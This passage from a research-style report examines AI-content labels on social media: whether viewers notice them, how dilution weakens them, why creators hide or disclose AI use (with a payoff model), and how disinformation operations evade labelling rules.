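In the headline experiment, stamps covered three-quarters of both the true and the false headlines, so a missing stamp carried no information, which is when the implied truth effect should vanish. Real platforms are far from that balance because few genuine pictures reach viewers with their credentials intact. Most people's cameras don't sign pictures, and platforms often strip the data from pictures that are signed. California's requirement that camera and phone makers offer the option of signing doesn't start until 2028. If 1% of genuine posts had an authenticity label, the probability that an unlabelled post is not genuine would rise only from 22.3% to 22.5%, and even a perfectly rational viewer would have no reason to react.

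High uptake would make people more suspicious of real footage that has no credentials. When some true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, people's willingness to share true headlines without one fell from about 41% to 35%. On a platform full of verified photographs, people would likewise doubt a witness who filmed a real flood with an old phone, or whose app removed the credentials on upload. News agencies would have the resources to sign everything, but the people whose footage is hardest to replace often would not.

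An authenticity label would also mean less than the stamps in the experiment did. "TRUE" meant that fact-checkers had confirmed the story, whereas Content Credentials describe only the file. The old recording of the mayor could carry a valid authenticity label and still frighten people about water that is now safe. People already seem to find false captions more credible when a picture lacks an AI label, and a "Verified" badge could make this worse. A label showing the recording date, where the signed data include one, would at least let residents see that the warning was ten years old.

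## Do people stop noticing labels?

Most of the experiments described so far put the label where participants would see it, and several explained it first. In a real feed, a label is one of many things on the screen, and a regular user may scroll past thousands of labels in a year. A common worry is label fatigue, in which people notice labels less or respond to them less as they see more of them. People use the term for three different problems, which need different evidence.

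The simplest problem is that people don't see the label. This can happen the first time a label appears, so it isn't strictly fatigue. To measure it, researchers would have to let people browse normally, without mentioning labels, and either track their eye movements or ask afterwards what they saw.

Habituation is a loss of attention caused by repetition. To show that labels cause it, a study would have to follow the same people for weeks or months. It would also have to compare them with people who had seen few labels, because attitudes to AI are changing anyway.

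Dilution happens when so many harmless posts carry labels that a label is a weak sign of risk. Even someone who read every label would then be right to worry less about each one. Testing for dilution mostly requires counting which kinds of posts carry labels.

### Labels that people miss

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (*AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. Some saw the original agency photograph, with or without its credit line. Others saw a closely matched AI-made image, with or without the label "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)" beneath it. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter. Afterwards, they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the picture was AI-generated.

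| Picture | Line beneath it | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | None | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph | Agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image | None | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image | AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the people who saw the uncredited photograph thought AI had made it, and nearly half of those who saw the labelled AI image thought AI had not. The label raised the share who thought AI had made the image by only 5.8 percentage points. If everyone who took in the label thought so, and everyone else answered as people did without it, then only about 11% took it in. With roughly 700 people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%.

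Participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, so they were not rushing. However, the question tested memory, so some people may have read the label and forgotten it.

Neither the AI image nor the label measurably changed how many people asked for the newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for it, even if they had seen the real photograph. Among people with the same belief, the label made no clear difference.

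Adena and colleagues conclude that belief about a picture's origin drives demand. This is plausible, but they could not assign beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the site might have both refused its newsletter and suspected its pictures. The team also isolated the change in belief that the label caused. This change lowered ratings of the site's quality, but its effect on newsletter requests was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

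Some people miss labels even when they have been told to read them. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people on a research campus read 12 short news articles, eight of which opened with a statement about the use of AI. The researchers told them to read the statement first, but six later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session.

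On social media, the position of the label adds to the problem. Ide, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Signals of Provenance*, interviewed 15 sighted and 13 blind or low-vision people while they looked at AI-made posts. Only five sighted participants, and no blind or low-vision participants, engaged with the one-line labels that platforms add. Participants relied more on titles, hashtags and comments written by users. YouTube put its notice inside the video description, which only two people opened unprompted. In Instagram's app, the label alternated with the location tag, so someone who glanced at a post could see the location and miss the label. Screen readers often failed to find labels and could not read notices that were part of the picture.

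These interviews show how people miss labels, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found much the same in five focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. Labels had played little part in most participants' experience online, and some had never heard of them.

### Can better design help?

Once people notice a label, they generally understand its basic message. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people, varying the tone, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content. People trusted some designs more than others, but the labels did not significantly change whether they said they would like, comment on or share the post.

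A label's wording affects what people infer from it. Epstein and colleagues, as described by Gamage and colleagues, found that people reliably connected "AI-generated" with content made by AI, but the term did poorly at identifying misleading content. "Manipulated" and "Not real" did better. People may not understand more technical wording at all. An accessibility specialist interviewed by Ide and colleagues called YouTube's phrase "altered or synthetic content" legalese.

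More detail seems to make a label more informative, but it also adds text that people may skip. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* that detailed labels on AI images seemed more transparent to users but did not change their engagement. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, most readers preferred a full paragraph to a single line, although some thought people would skip the paragraph as they do cookie banners. Many suggested a short label that expands when tapped, which would suit curious readers but would not help people who never notice the short label.

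The eye-tracking results from the same experiment suggest that a vague label can be distracting. People who saw one-line statements fixed their eyes on the page for about a fifth longer than people who saw detailed ones. Prajod and colleagues think a short statement tells readers that AI was involved but not what it did, so they search the article for clues. But only 30 people provided usable eye-tracking data, so one group may have included more slow readers. The measurements also covered the whole page, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the label.

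*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found that a label in the corner of a picture of a face changed how its 30 participants examined the picture, but had little effect on their total looking time. Their eyes stopped more often, but for less time at each stop. Each face appeared alone on a screen for four seconds, which makes a label much easier to notice than it would be in a moving feed.

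### Does repetition wear labels out?

There seems to be no adequate study of habituation to AI labels. Wang and colleagues showed people a label only once and note that repeated labelling might have a different effect. Prajod and colleagues call for studies that follow readers over time. In the EEG experiment, each person saw 160 labelled faces in about 45 minutes, but the analysis compares labelled and unlabelled faces across the whole session, so it does not show whether responses faded.

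A platform could test whether repetition makes people notice labels less. It could randomly assign users to see many or few labelled posts for several months, then show both groups the same new labelled posts. If the group that had seen many noticed the new labels less often, repetition would be the likely cause. Comparing surveys from 2024 and 2026 would not settle the question, because people have also become more used to AI itself.

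The closest evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw the same warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people increasingly ignored warnings about the permissions that phone apps requested, but this happened more slowly when the warnings' appearance changed.

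People could stop noticing AI labels in the same way, but the two are only loosely comparable. A security warning interrupts people and makes them choose, so they have a reason to get rid of it quickly. An AI label requires no decision and is easy to ignore from the start, so it has less attention to lose. Repetition might even help at first by teaching people where to look. One participant interviewed by Ide and colleagues looked for Instagram's label near the bottom of the post because TikTok puts its label there. Repeatedly changing the label, the remedy that worked for security warnings, might therefore backfire by making it harder to recognise.

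### When most labels are on harmless posts

Dilution can occur even if people pay as much attention to labels as before. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 posts in a feed are deceptive and that 30% of those, or six, carry an AI label. Suppose also that 60% of harmless AI-made posts are labelled. The table shows what happens as harmless AI-made posts become more common.

| Harmless AI-made posts per 1,000 | Labelled harmless posts | Labelled deceptive posts | Chance that a labelled post is deceptive |
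|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6 | 9% |
| 300 | 180 | 6 | 3% |
| 500 | 300 | 6 | 2% |

In the first feed, a label raises the chance that a post is deceptive from 2% to 9%, so it is a useful sign of risk. In the last feed, the chance is 2% with or without a label. Both feeds contain the same amount of deception, and the same share of deceptive posts is labelled in each.

The dilution gets worse as more honest users label their AI-made posts. If 90% of the harmless AI-made posts in the last feed were labelled, only 6 of 456 labelled posts, or 1.3%, would be deceptive. A label would then be a weak sign that a post was honest.

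Residents can still learn from an "AI-generated" label on the mayor clip that the footage is not a recording of a real speech, however many harmless clips carry the same label. Dilution matters because many viewers also use the label to judge whether a claim is true, and it becomes less reliable for that purpose as harmless AI-made posts spread. If viewers learn this, labels should reduce their belief in true posts less, but also protect them less against false ones.

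### Meta's change from "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Labels can also become less informative when they cover very different uses of AI. In 2024 Meta began labelling images "Made with AI" when its software found signs of AI in them. These signs included marks that editing programs could add when a photographer had used AI only for retouching. Users complained that Meta had wrongly flagged their real photographs, and within months it changed the label to "AI info", which users could open for details.

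Meta's new label, "AI info", no longer implied that AI had made the whole picture, but it also gave viewers less information. It could appear on both a photograph with a blemish removed and an invented scene, and viewers would have to tap it to learn more. The change mainly made the label more accurate, but because the label covers both kinds of picture, it remains a poor guide to which ones might mislead.

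Separate labels for generated and edited content could restore some of that information. The March 2026 draft of the EU's code of practice proposed one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for content that AI had modified. But Sekwenz (2026) points out in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that some cases, such as beauty filters, extended backgrounds and swapped faces, are hard to classify. The distinction also doesn't reflect risk. A real street scene with a fake explosion added would count as modified, while a fully generated picture of a pie would get the apparently more serious label.

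In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) tried a more precise method, an experimental feed that lets creators mark which parts of a picture AI changed and explain why. Viewers can choose to blur those parts and show the explanation on top, which makes the disclosure very hard to miss. The 15 viewers who tested the feed used the explanations to judge posts, but they did not always trust what a picture showed, even when they approved of its disclosure. The method also depends on creators marking the right areas.

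### Should platforms label only risky content?

Labelling fewer harmless posts would counter dilution. In the feed with 500 harmless AI-made posts, suppose reviewers still labelled six deceptive posts but mistakenly labelled only 5% of the harmless ones. Then 6 of the 31 labelled posts would be deceptive, or 19% instead of 2%. If they mistakenly labelled 20% of the harmless posts, that share would be about 6%.

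Labelling errors can be common in practice. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels that found 37.3% of the videos examined were harmless but labelled, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but unlabelled. A mistaken warning can be more damaging than a mistaken "AI-generated" label because it suggests that the person posting is misleading people.

Even careful reviewers would disagree about what is risky. Some participants in the focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues initially wanted labels only on contentious pictures, such as those of politicians or world events, and not on pictures of dogs or pies. They struggled to decide what counted as contentious, for example when a picture might upset only a few people, and most participants decided that platforms should label every AI-generated image. Half also worried that whoever ran the system would use it to push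 an agenda, which would be harder under a rule that covered every AI-generated image.

Platforms already judge risk when they remove or demote posts. The EU keeps a database of these decisions, and Sekwenz found about 153 million reports in its "synthetic media" category up to April 2026. Roughly 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and 1.4 million for labels. The reports do not show that platforms acted because the content was synthetic, and many ordinary AI labels may never appear in the database. Still, platforms seem to remove much of what they judge most harmful, so a risk label would mainly help with suspicious posts that platforms leave up.

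The EU's deepfake rule is a compromise because it applies to content that would falsely appear authentic, whether or not it is harmful. It excludes illustrations and obvious fantasy but still covers harmless pictures that look real.

A platform could keep a plain, consistent label for realistic AI-made content and add a more prominent warning to the few posts that someone has checked and found misleading. Viewers would then have a reason to notice the warning. Such warnings also lower belief in a post more than labels about its origin do. But viewers might assume that a post with only the plain label had passed the check.

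## Why do ordinary creators disclose or hide their use of AI?

Most people who post AI-made content are probably not trying to deceive anyone, but they still have to decide whether to say they used AI. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* lists deciding where to require disclosure as one of TikTok's difficulties. Some creators presumably leave the disclosure setting off because they forget or think the rule doesn't cover their post. Others have a reason to leave it off, since labelled work tends to get fewer likes and earn less money.

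### Fewer likes

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how people responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. The published version (Carney et al., *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) combines the TikTok data with eight preregistered experiments. The data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary of the research in the Science Says newsletter. Disclosure reduced a post's likes by 7 to 8% and a combined measure of engagement by 7%.

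A simple comparison of labelled and unlabelled posts would be misleading, because creators who label by choice may make different kinds of posts or have audiences who don't mind AI. The date of the mandatory rule helps because creators didn't choose it, and the rule led some to disclose who would otherwise have kept quiet. Comparing posts from before and after that date could still mislead if creators changed what they posted when the rule arrived, or if TikTok recommended labelled posts to fewer people. The experiments also found that disclosure reduced engagement, and they are less exposed to these problems because the researchers controlled who saw a disclosure.

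Carney and colleagues attribute the loss to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a follower feels with a creator. People who saw a disclosure thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort, and they felt 14.5% less connected to the creator. The researchers tested and rejected other explanations, including doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that the difference in connection disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded hard to use, Photoshop's neural filters.

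If this explanation is right, disclosing AI use mostly hurts creators whose followers care about them as people. An anonymous account that posts AI-made clips all day has little connection with its followers to lose, and AI saves it so much work that 7% fewer likes may hardly matter. Tubefilter (2026) cites a finding by the video-editing company Kapwing that low-effort AI videos make up more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts.

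Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), a team at Copenhagen Business School, found much larger losses. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports their two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people. Participants viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and others informative, such as a description of a new product. The school's own account, Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the drops in emotional engagement compared with the human-created label.

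| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | About 24 percentage points | About 46 percentage points |
| Informative | About 13 percentage points | About 27 percentage points |

The 46-point figure and TikTok's 7% can both be right. Seeger and colleagues asked people how they felt after looking at labelled profiles, whereas many TikTok users never notice the label. The comparison group in the Seeger study also saw a "human-created" label, which ordinary TikTok posts don't carry and which may have made those posts more appealing. The TikTok figure is a better guide to what creators lose today, while the Copenhagen figures suggest how much more they could lose if platforms made labels hard to miss.

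Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make AI labels easy to overlook so that they can comply without losing engagement, and that by Meta's own figures only about 0.006% of users engaged with its labels. This may be starting to change. In May 2026 YouTube announced that it would move its labels to just below the player on standard videos and onto the picture in Shorts. Making labels more visible helps viewers but also gives creators a stronger reason to avoid them.

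The timing of a label also mattered. When participants learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced an emotional post, the loss shrank by about 13 points. Late disclosure did not reduce the loss for posts that AI had generated entirely, perhaps because people felt misled. The EU's rules also don't allow professional creators to delay the label on a deepfake.

Some studies find no loss of engagement when creators disclose AI use. Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs, and none changed people's stated willingness to like or share a post. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* reports that disclosure increased engagement with short videos, even though viewers thought less of their quality. Disclosure seems to do the most harm in creative writing. National Affairs' *Selling advice* summarises 16 preregistered experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, with 27,491 participants, which found a consistent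 penalty for writing credited to AI. How much creators lose by disclosing AI use therefore seems to depend heavily on what the audience values in the work.

### Less money on Kickstarter

Likes are free to give, so they may not predict how people spend money. On 29 August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to declare any use of AI under the heading "Use of AI" on the project page. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) used this rule to estimate how disclosure affects funding. The study covered 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, and classed a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of about 130 keywords, such as "neural network" or "ChatGPT".

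They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in funding for AI-related projects with the change for all other projects over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general fall in crowdfunding. After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than the comparison implied they would have without it. They also became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal, and Kickstarter projects that miss their goal get nothing.

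In the year before the rule, funding for the two groups followed similar trends, which supports comparing them. But the method can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that affected only AI-related projects after August 2023. For example, backers may have been growing tired of AI in general, or cheap new tools may have brought in weaker projects.

Many of the AI-related projects also had no disclosure. Only 5.9% of all projects after the rule, about 1,220, had one. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, about two in five of them had a disclosure. Some creators of the rest may have mentioned AI without using it, and others may have hidden their use of it. The 39.8% loss is therefore an average over projects with and without a disclosure, and the loss for those with one could be larger.

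A second comparison matched each project that disclosed AI use to a similar project from before the disclosure rule. Its coefficients imply that funding fell by about 63%. But nobody knows whether the earlier projects had used AI, so this figure may combine the effect of disclosing AI use with the effect of using it.

The way creators disclosed made a large difference. Wang and Liang had a language model rate the disclosures, and used a separate program to score their emotional tone. The estimates for funding imply the following differences between projects that disclosed:

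- Projects in which AI produced most of the output raised about 55% less than those in which it had a supporting role.
- Projects with specific, clearly explained disclosures raised about twice as much as those with vague ones.
- Projects with personal, sincere-sounding disclosures also raised about twice as much as those with impersonal ones.
- Projects with very enthusiastic disclosures raised about 40% less than those with more restrained ones.

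Creators who write careful disclosures may also run better projects, so the researchers tested each feature of the disclosures in an experiment. They had ChatGPT rewrite real disclosures to reverse one feature, then asked people how willing they would be to pledge, on a seven-point scale. Specific wording raised the average from 3.2 to 4.8, and sincere wording raised it from 2.7 to 4.3. Disclosing heavy use of AI lowered it from 4.6 to 1.9, mainly because participants thought the creator less competent. An enthusiastic tone lowered it from 4.6 to 3.2 because participants suspected exaggerated claims about AI.

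These experiments were small, with about 40 people in each group. They support the advice about wording, but because everyone saw some kind of disclosure, they don't test whether disclosing costs creators money. They also show that ChatGPT can change how sincere a disclosure sounds, so backers can't rely on a sincere tone as a sign of an honest creator.

### A model of the creator's choice

A creator who expects a label to cost money has to weigh that loss against the risk of getting caught without one. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, turn this choice into a mathematical model. Each creator makes one piece of content, and its revenue depends on how good viewers think it is. The model uses these quantities:

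- *v* is the quality of AI-made content, where human-made content has a quality of 1.
- *c* is the cost of making the content by hand.
- *δ* is the fraction of that cost that remains when the creator uses AI.
- *r* is the share of revenue that the platform takes as commission.
- *β* is the probability that the platform's detector classifies content correctly.
- *f* is the fraction of the content's value that survives an AI label. It runs from 0 to 1 and differs between creators, because some audiences and subjects tolerate AI better than others.
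- *k* is the fraction of the remaining value that survives if the platform catches a creator hiding AI use.
- *p* is the penalty that the platform imposes on a creator it catches.

Under a disclosure rule, the creator has three options, with these payoffs:

No AI: 1 − *r* − *c*

Concealed AI: (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*

Disclosed AI: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*

A creator who conceals AI use earns the full value *v* if the detector misses it. If the detector catches it, the content loses value because of both the label and the broken trust, and the creator also incurs the penalty. A creator who discloses always takes the loss from the label but avoids the loss of trust and the penalty.

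Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detection probability of 0.6, a trust discount of 0.8, a commission of 0.3 and a cost of 0.5. Suppose also that AI content is slightly better than human work (*v* = 1.2) and costs half as much to make (*δ* = 0.5). Take a creator whose content keeps 60% of its value when labelled, which is close to the average loss on Kickstarter. With no penalty, the payoffs are:

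- No AI: 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.20
- Concealed AI: 0.7 × [0.6 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 1.2) + 0.4 × 1.2] − 0.25 = 0.33
- Disclosed AI: 0.7 × 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.25

The creator does best by hiding the use of AI, even though the platform will probably detect it. A penalty of 0.25 would reduce the payoff of concealment to 0.22, and the creator would disclose instead.

Other creators respond differently to the same penalty.

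| Value that survives a label (*f*) | Choice with no penalty | Choice with a penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | No AI | No AI |
| 0.28 to 0.54 | Concealed AI | No AI |
| 0.54 to 0.77 | Concealed AI | Disclosed AI |
| Above 0.77 | Disclosed AI | Disclosed AI |

In this example, the penalty stops creators from hiding their use of AI, but only some of them start to disclose it. The others go back to making content by hand, because their audiences would punish them too heavily for a label.

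In the model, even a small loss from disclosure can make hiding AI use more profitable when detection is rare, which may also explain why so many creators don't disclose. If revenue follows likes, the 7% loss measured on TikTok corresponds to an *f* of 0.93. A creator with that *f* would disclose at the paper's detection rate even with no penalty, but would earn more by hiding the AI use if the chance of getting caught were below about 27%.

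### Why a platform might stop punishing concealment

The platform in the model chooses the penalty that maximizes its commission. With no penalty, the platform and a creator who uses AI agree about whether to disclose, since each takes a share of the same revenue. They disagree about whether the creator should use AI at all, because only the creator benefits from lower production costs. Some creators therefore switch to AI even though viewers like the result less, and a penalty helps the platform by pushing them back to human work.

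The penalty also costs the platform money. It makes other creators disclose when they would have earned more by concealing, so viewers discount their content and the platform's commission shrinks. As AI improves, the platform gains from a return to human work in fewer cases and loses more revenue on each discounted piece of AI content, until the penalty costs more than it brings in. In the example, the best penalty is about 0.31 when AI content is between 1.3 and 1.9 times as good as human work, and zero above that. Better detection also lowers the platform's profit once AI is good enough.

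This result depends on the platform having no other reason to enforce the rule. Wu and colleagues' model includes no legal fines, and viewers who discover hidden AI use lose trust in the creator but not in the platform. China's regulators have penalised companies that failed to label, which gives platforms there another reason to enforce the rule. But where the law leaves enforcement to platforms, they may, if the model is right, enforce the rule less just as AI content becomes most convincing.

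Disclosure rules also lower creators' total surplus, meaning their combined payoff after costs. Without a rule, a creator who uses AI gets a label only if the detector catches the AI use, and faces neither a penalty nor the extra loss of trust. The creator in the example would earn 0.39 without a rule, 0.33 by concealing AI use under the rule, or 0.25 by disclosing it. Creators who use no AI earn 0.20 either way, so the rule leaves some creators worse off without benefiting any others.

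That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which leave out ways that creators could gain. If labels make people trust unlabelled posts slightly more, as some of the experiments on implied authenticity found, creators who don't use AI might earn more under a labelling rule. A creator known for honest labelling might also win followers.

### A publisher who needs to be believed

The creators in the model earn money from engagement, and some can earn a lot from content that viewers know is AI-made. The model doesn't include publishers who gain only if viewers believe them. The maker of the mayor clip, for example, wants residents to think the tap water is unsafe and gains nothing from those who merely enjoy the video.

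A small change to the model covers this case. Let *B* be what the publisher gains from an unlabelled post, *s* the fraction of that gain that survives a label, and *P* the cost of getting caught. Disclosing brings in *sB*. Concealing brings in *B* if the detector misses the post and *sB* − *P* if it doesn't. Concealing is therefore better whenever:

(1 − *β*)(1 − *s*)*B* > *βP*

Someone using a throwaway account has almost nothing to lose, so *P* is close to zero. The condition then holds whenever a label does any damage and detection is less than certain, so the publisher will not disclose.

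Ordinary creators have a reputation to lose. In the model by Wu and colleagues, no creator would gain by disclosing AI use if getting caught caused no loss of trust (*k* = 1) and there were no penalty. Fear of losing their audience leads some creators to disclose even without enforcement, but a deceptive actor with no lasting audience doesn't have that fear.

A large enough penalty could, in theory, still make disclosing pay better than hiding. Suppose that 40% of the gain from the lie survives a label, roughly what remained of the deepfake's influence in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment after a specific warning. If the platform catches 60% of unlabelled posts, the penalty must exceed 40% of the gain. If it catches 10%, the penalty must be more than five times the gain, and somebody must be able to collect it. Even then, if the label removed all of the gain (*s* = 0), the publisher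 would do better to post nothing than to disclose.

Labelling a written argument as AI-generated seems to weaken its persuasive effect little, if at all, so *s* is close to 1. A propagandist would therefore lose little by disclosing the use of AI, but would also gain little.

### Where voluntary labels end up

Creators label most readily when a label takes little value away from their content. In the example without a penalty, the only creators who disclose are those whose content would keep more than 77% of its value with a label. They probably post obvious fantasy, product explainers or demonstrations of AI tools, where it hardly matters whether a scene really happened. The experiments suggest that the label's effect on audiences depends on the content. In the Copenhagen experiment, the label did less damage to informative posts than to emotional ones, and the 105 participants in *Examining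 the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* trusted and engaged with AI-generated images more when the stakes were low.

Because of this selection effect, voluntary labels appear mostly on harmless content. People have the strongest reason to avoid a label when their posts work only if viewers think they are real. This applies to deceptive actors, but also to some ordinary creators. Someone who posts an invented animal rescue may only want views, but the video gets them because people think the rescue was real.

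The effect also makes voluntary labels look less harmful to creators than they are. If the creators who label their posts are those with the least to lose, a comparison of labelled and unlabelled posts will show only a small difference in likes. A platform that relied on this comparison could wrongly conclude that a mandatory rule would do just as little harm to the remaining creators.

Enforcement extends labelling to creators who lose more by disclosing, but those who lose least disclose first. If audiences' tolerance of AI is spread evenly, as Wu and colleagues assume, the penalty of 0.25 doubles the share of ordinary creators who disclose, from 23% to 46%. The penalty produces no labels from a deceptive actor who loses nothing by abandoning an account.

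## How do deceptive actors respond to labelling rules?

Deceptive actors can ignore a labelling rule, remove the marks from a file, choose a tool that adds none, or deceive people in ways that AI labels don't cover. Investigators documented all of these tactics in 2025 and 2026. There is much less evidence that labelling rules caused them, since scammers and influence operations used several of them before the rules existed.

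Much of what is known comes from threat reports, in which AI companies and independent investigators describe operations they have uncovered. An AI company often can't see what its users do with other companies' tools. Threat reports also leave out operations that nobody caught, which may be the most careful ones.

### Leaving the label off

One recent operation used at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts to reach Canadians. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), an investigation for Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, counted 3,201 videos from these accounts between 7 August and 4 November 2026, with 22.1 million plays. Most were about Canada, especially its trade war with the United States. The most popular story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump, was invented. None of the videos disclosed the use of AI, although both platforms require creators to disclose realistic AI-made video.

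Misleading posts on X rarely mention AI either. The earlier figure, that about 1% of posts with corrective notes mention AI, comes from *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), which covers more than 150,000 pairs of posts and notes. About 14% of the pairs involved AI-made images or videos. Even if every post that mentioned AI was among that 14%, no more than about 7% of the posts with AI-made media disclosed it in their text. Some of the other posters probably thought the image or video was real.

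The threat of EU fines might make professional deceivers declare AI use more often, but nobody seems to have tested this prediction by comparing deceptive posts from before and after Article 50 took effect four months ago.

### Removing marks

Determined people can remove or forge provenance marks, and in China they can pay someone to do it. According to *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, reporters searched shopping and social media sites for phrases such as "AI mark removal" and found basic tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services for thousands of yuan. OCPL describes paid services on the shopping site Taobao and open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub.

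This market is the closest thing to direct evidence of a response to a labelling rule, because it sells label removal. However, AI companies also use visible watermarks as branding, so some demand would exist without the rule. Many customers may also not want to deceive anyone. An artist may be happy to disclose using AI but not want a large watermark across the picture, and some people look for ways to evade detection after platforms wrongly flag their own work as AI-generated. Neither Xinhua nor OCPL estimates how many customers are deceptive actors.

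Users can also get files without a visible label from AI companies, since China's rules allow this under certain conditions. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina sells watermark-free files as a premium feature. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the watermark-free option. In both cases the hidden metadata must stay in the file, so a platform can still recognise the file as AI-generated unless someone removes the metadata.

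In April 2026, the regulator penalised the managers of three ByteDance services, including Dreamina, known in China as Jimeng. The regulator's statement, as Reuters reported it, gave no details, so it is unclear whether the paid tier was part of the problem.

### Using tools that add no marks

ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no visible watermark by default. It doesn't have to follow China's labelling rules, but people in China can access it and post its videos on Chinese platforms. OCPL argues that closing this gap would probably require countries to coordinate their standards.

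Influence operations already switch between tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of banned users seemed to use several companies' models. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The same user described other operations that ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers.

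These users had other reasons to switch, since ChatGPT had refused some of their requests and OpenAI bans the accounts it catches. OpenAI does not suggest that any of them chose a tool because it added no marks. More deceivers may choose tools for that reason as the large companies adopt marks, because people who run a model on their own computers have more control over its output, but this is still a prediction.

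Some deceivers still use tools that add marks. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation identified a Russian campaign of AI-made TikTok videos that falsely showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering near Pokrovsk. Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* describes similar clips made with Sora 2, a video generator that adds both metadata and a moving watermark.

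When a file has no marks, platforms must rely on classifiers, which can quickly become outdated. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on images from corrected posts. One specialised detector caught 75% of the AI-made images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, and the other five systems also got worse. The researchers didn't retrain any of the systems on newer images, though a platform presumably would.

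### Mixing real and generated material

The network aimed at Canadians took real footage of influencers, added AI-generated voices and redrew their lips. One video looped 21 seconds of the American creator Ashley Hetherington talking about dating to make 200 seconds of commentary on Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. TikTok put an AI label on only 4% of the videos the network made from real creators' footage.

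That is far below the 33% of deepfakes that carried a platform label in the search by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The difference is consistent with evidence that detectors struggle with partly AI-made content, but missing metadata or tools that add no marks could also explain it.

Other operations have mixed real and generated material. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes French-language videos in which an AI-generated newsreader appeared between clips of real events in Africa. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a real photograph of a data centre, edited with AI, that a probably fake account posted on X.

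Mixing real footage with AI-generated material has advantages unrelated to labels. Real footage provides a believable person and setting, and it leaves operators with less to generate. The lower chance of being labelled may just be a side effect.

Deceivers can also avoid using AI-generated video or audio. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) reports on "ghost creators", paid actors who read out AI-written political scripts. Their nearly identical videos attack Democrats and reach millions of viewers. A label for synthetic video would not apply, because the actors and their voices are real.

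### Moving to text, private chats and false identities

The best-documented change of tactics is by Stop News, OpenAI's name for the operation with the AI newsreader. In 2024 the operation relied unusually heavily on AI-generated images, but by 2025 it had turned mainly to text and rarely generated images with OpenAI's models. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, dates the drop in images to when Meta and OpenAI published reports exposing the operation. Exposure therefore probably caused the change. The EU's labelling duties had not yet begun to apply.

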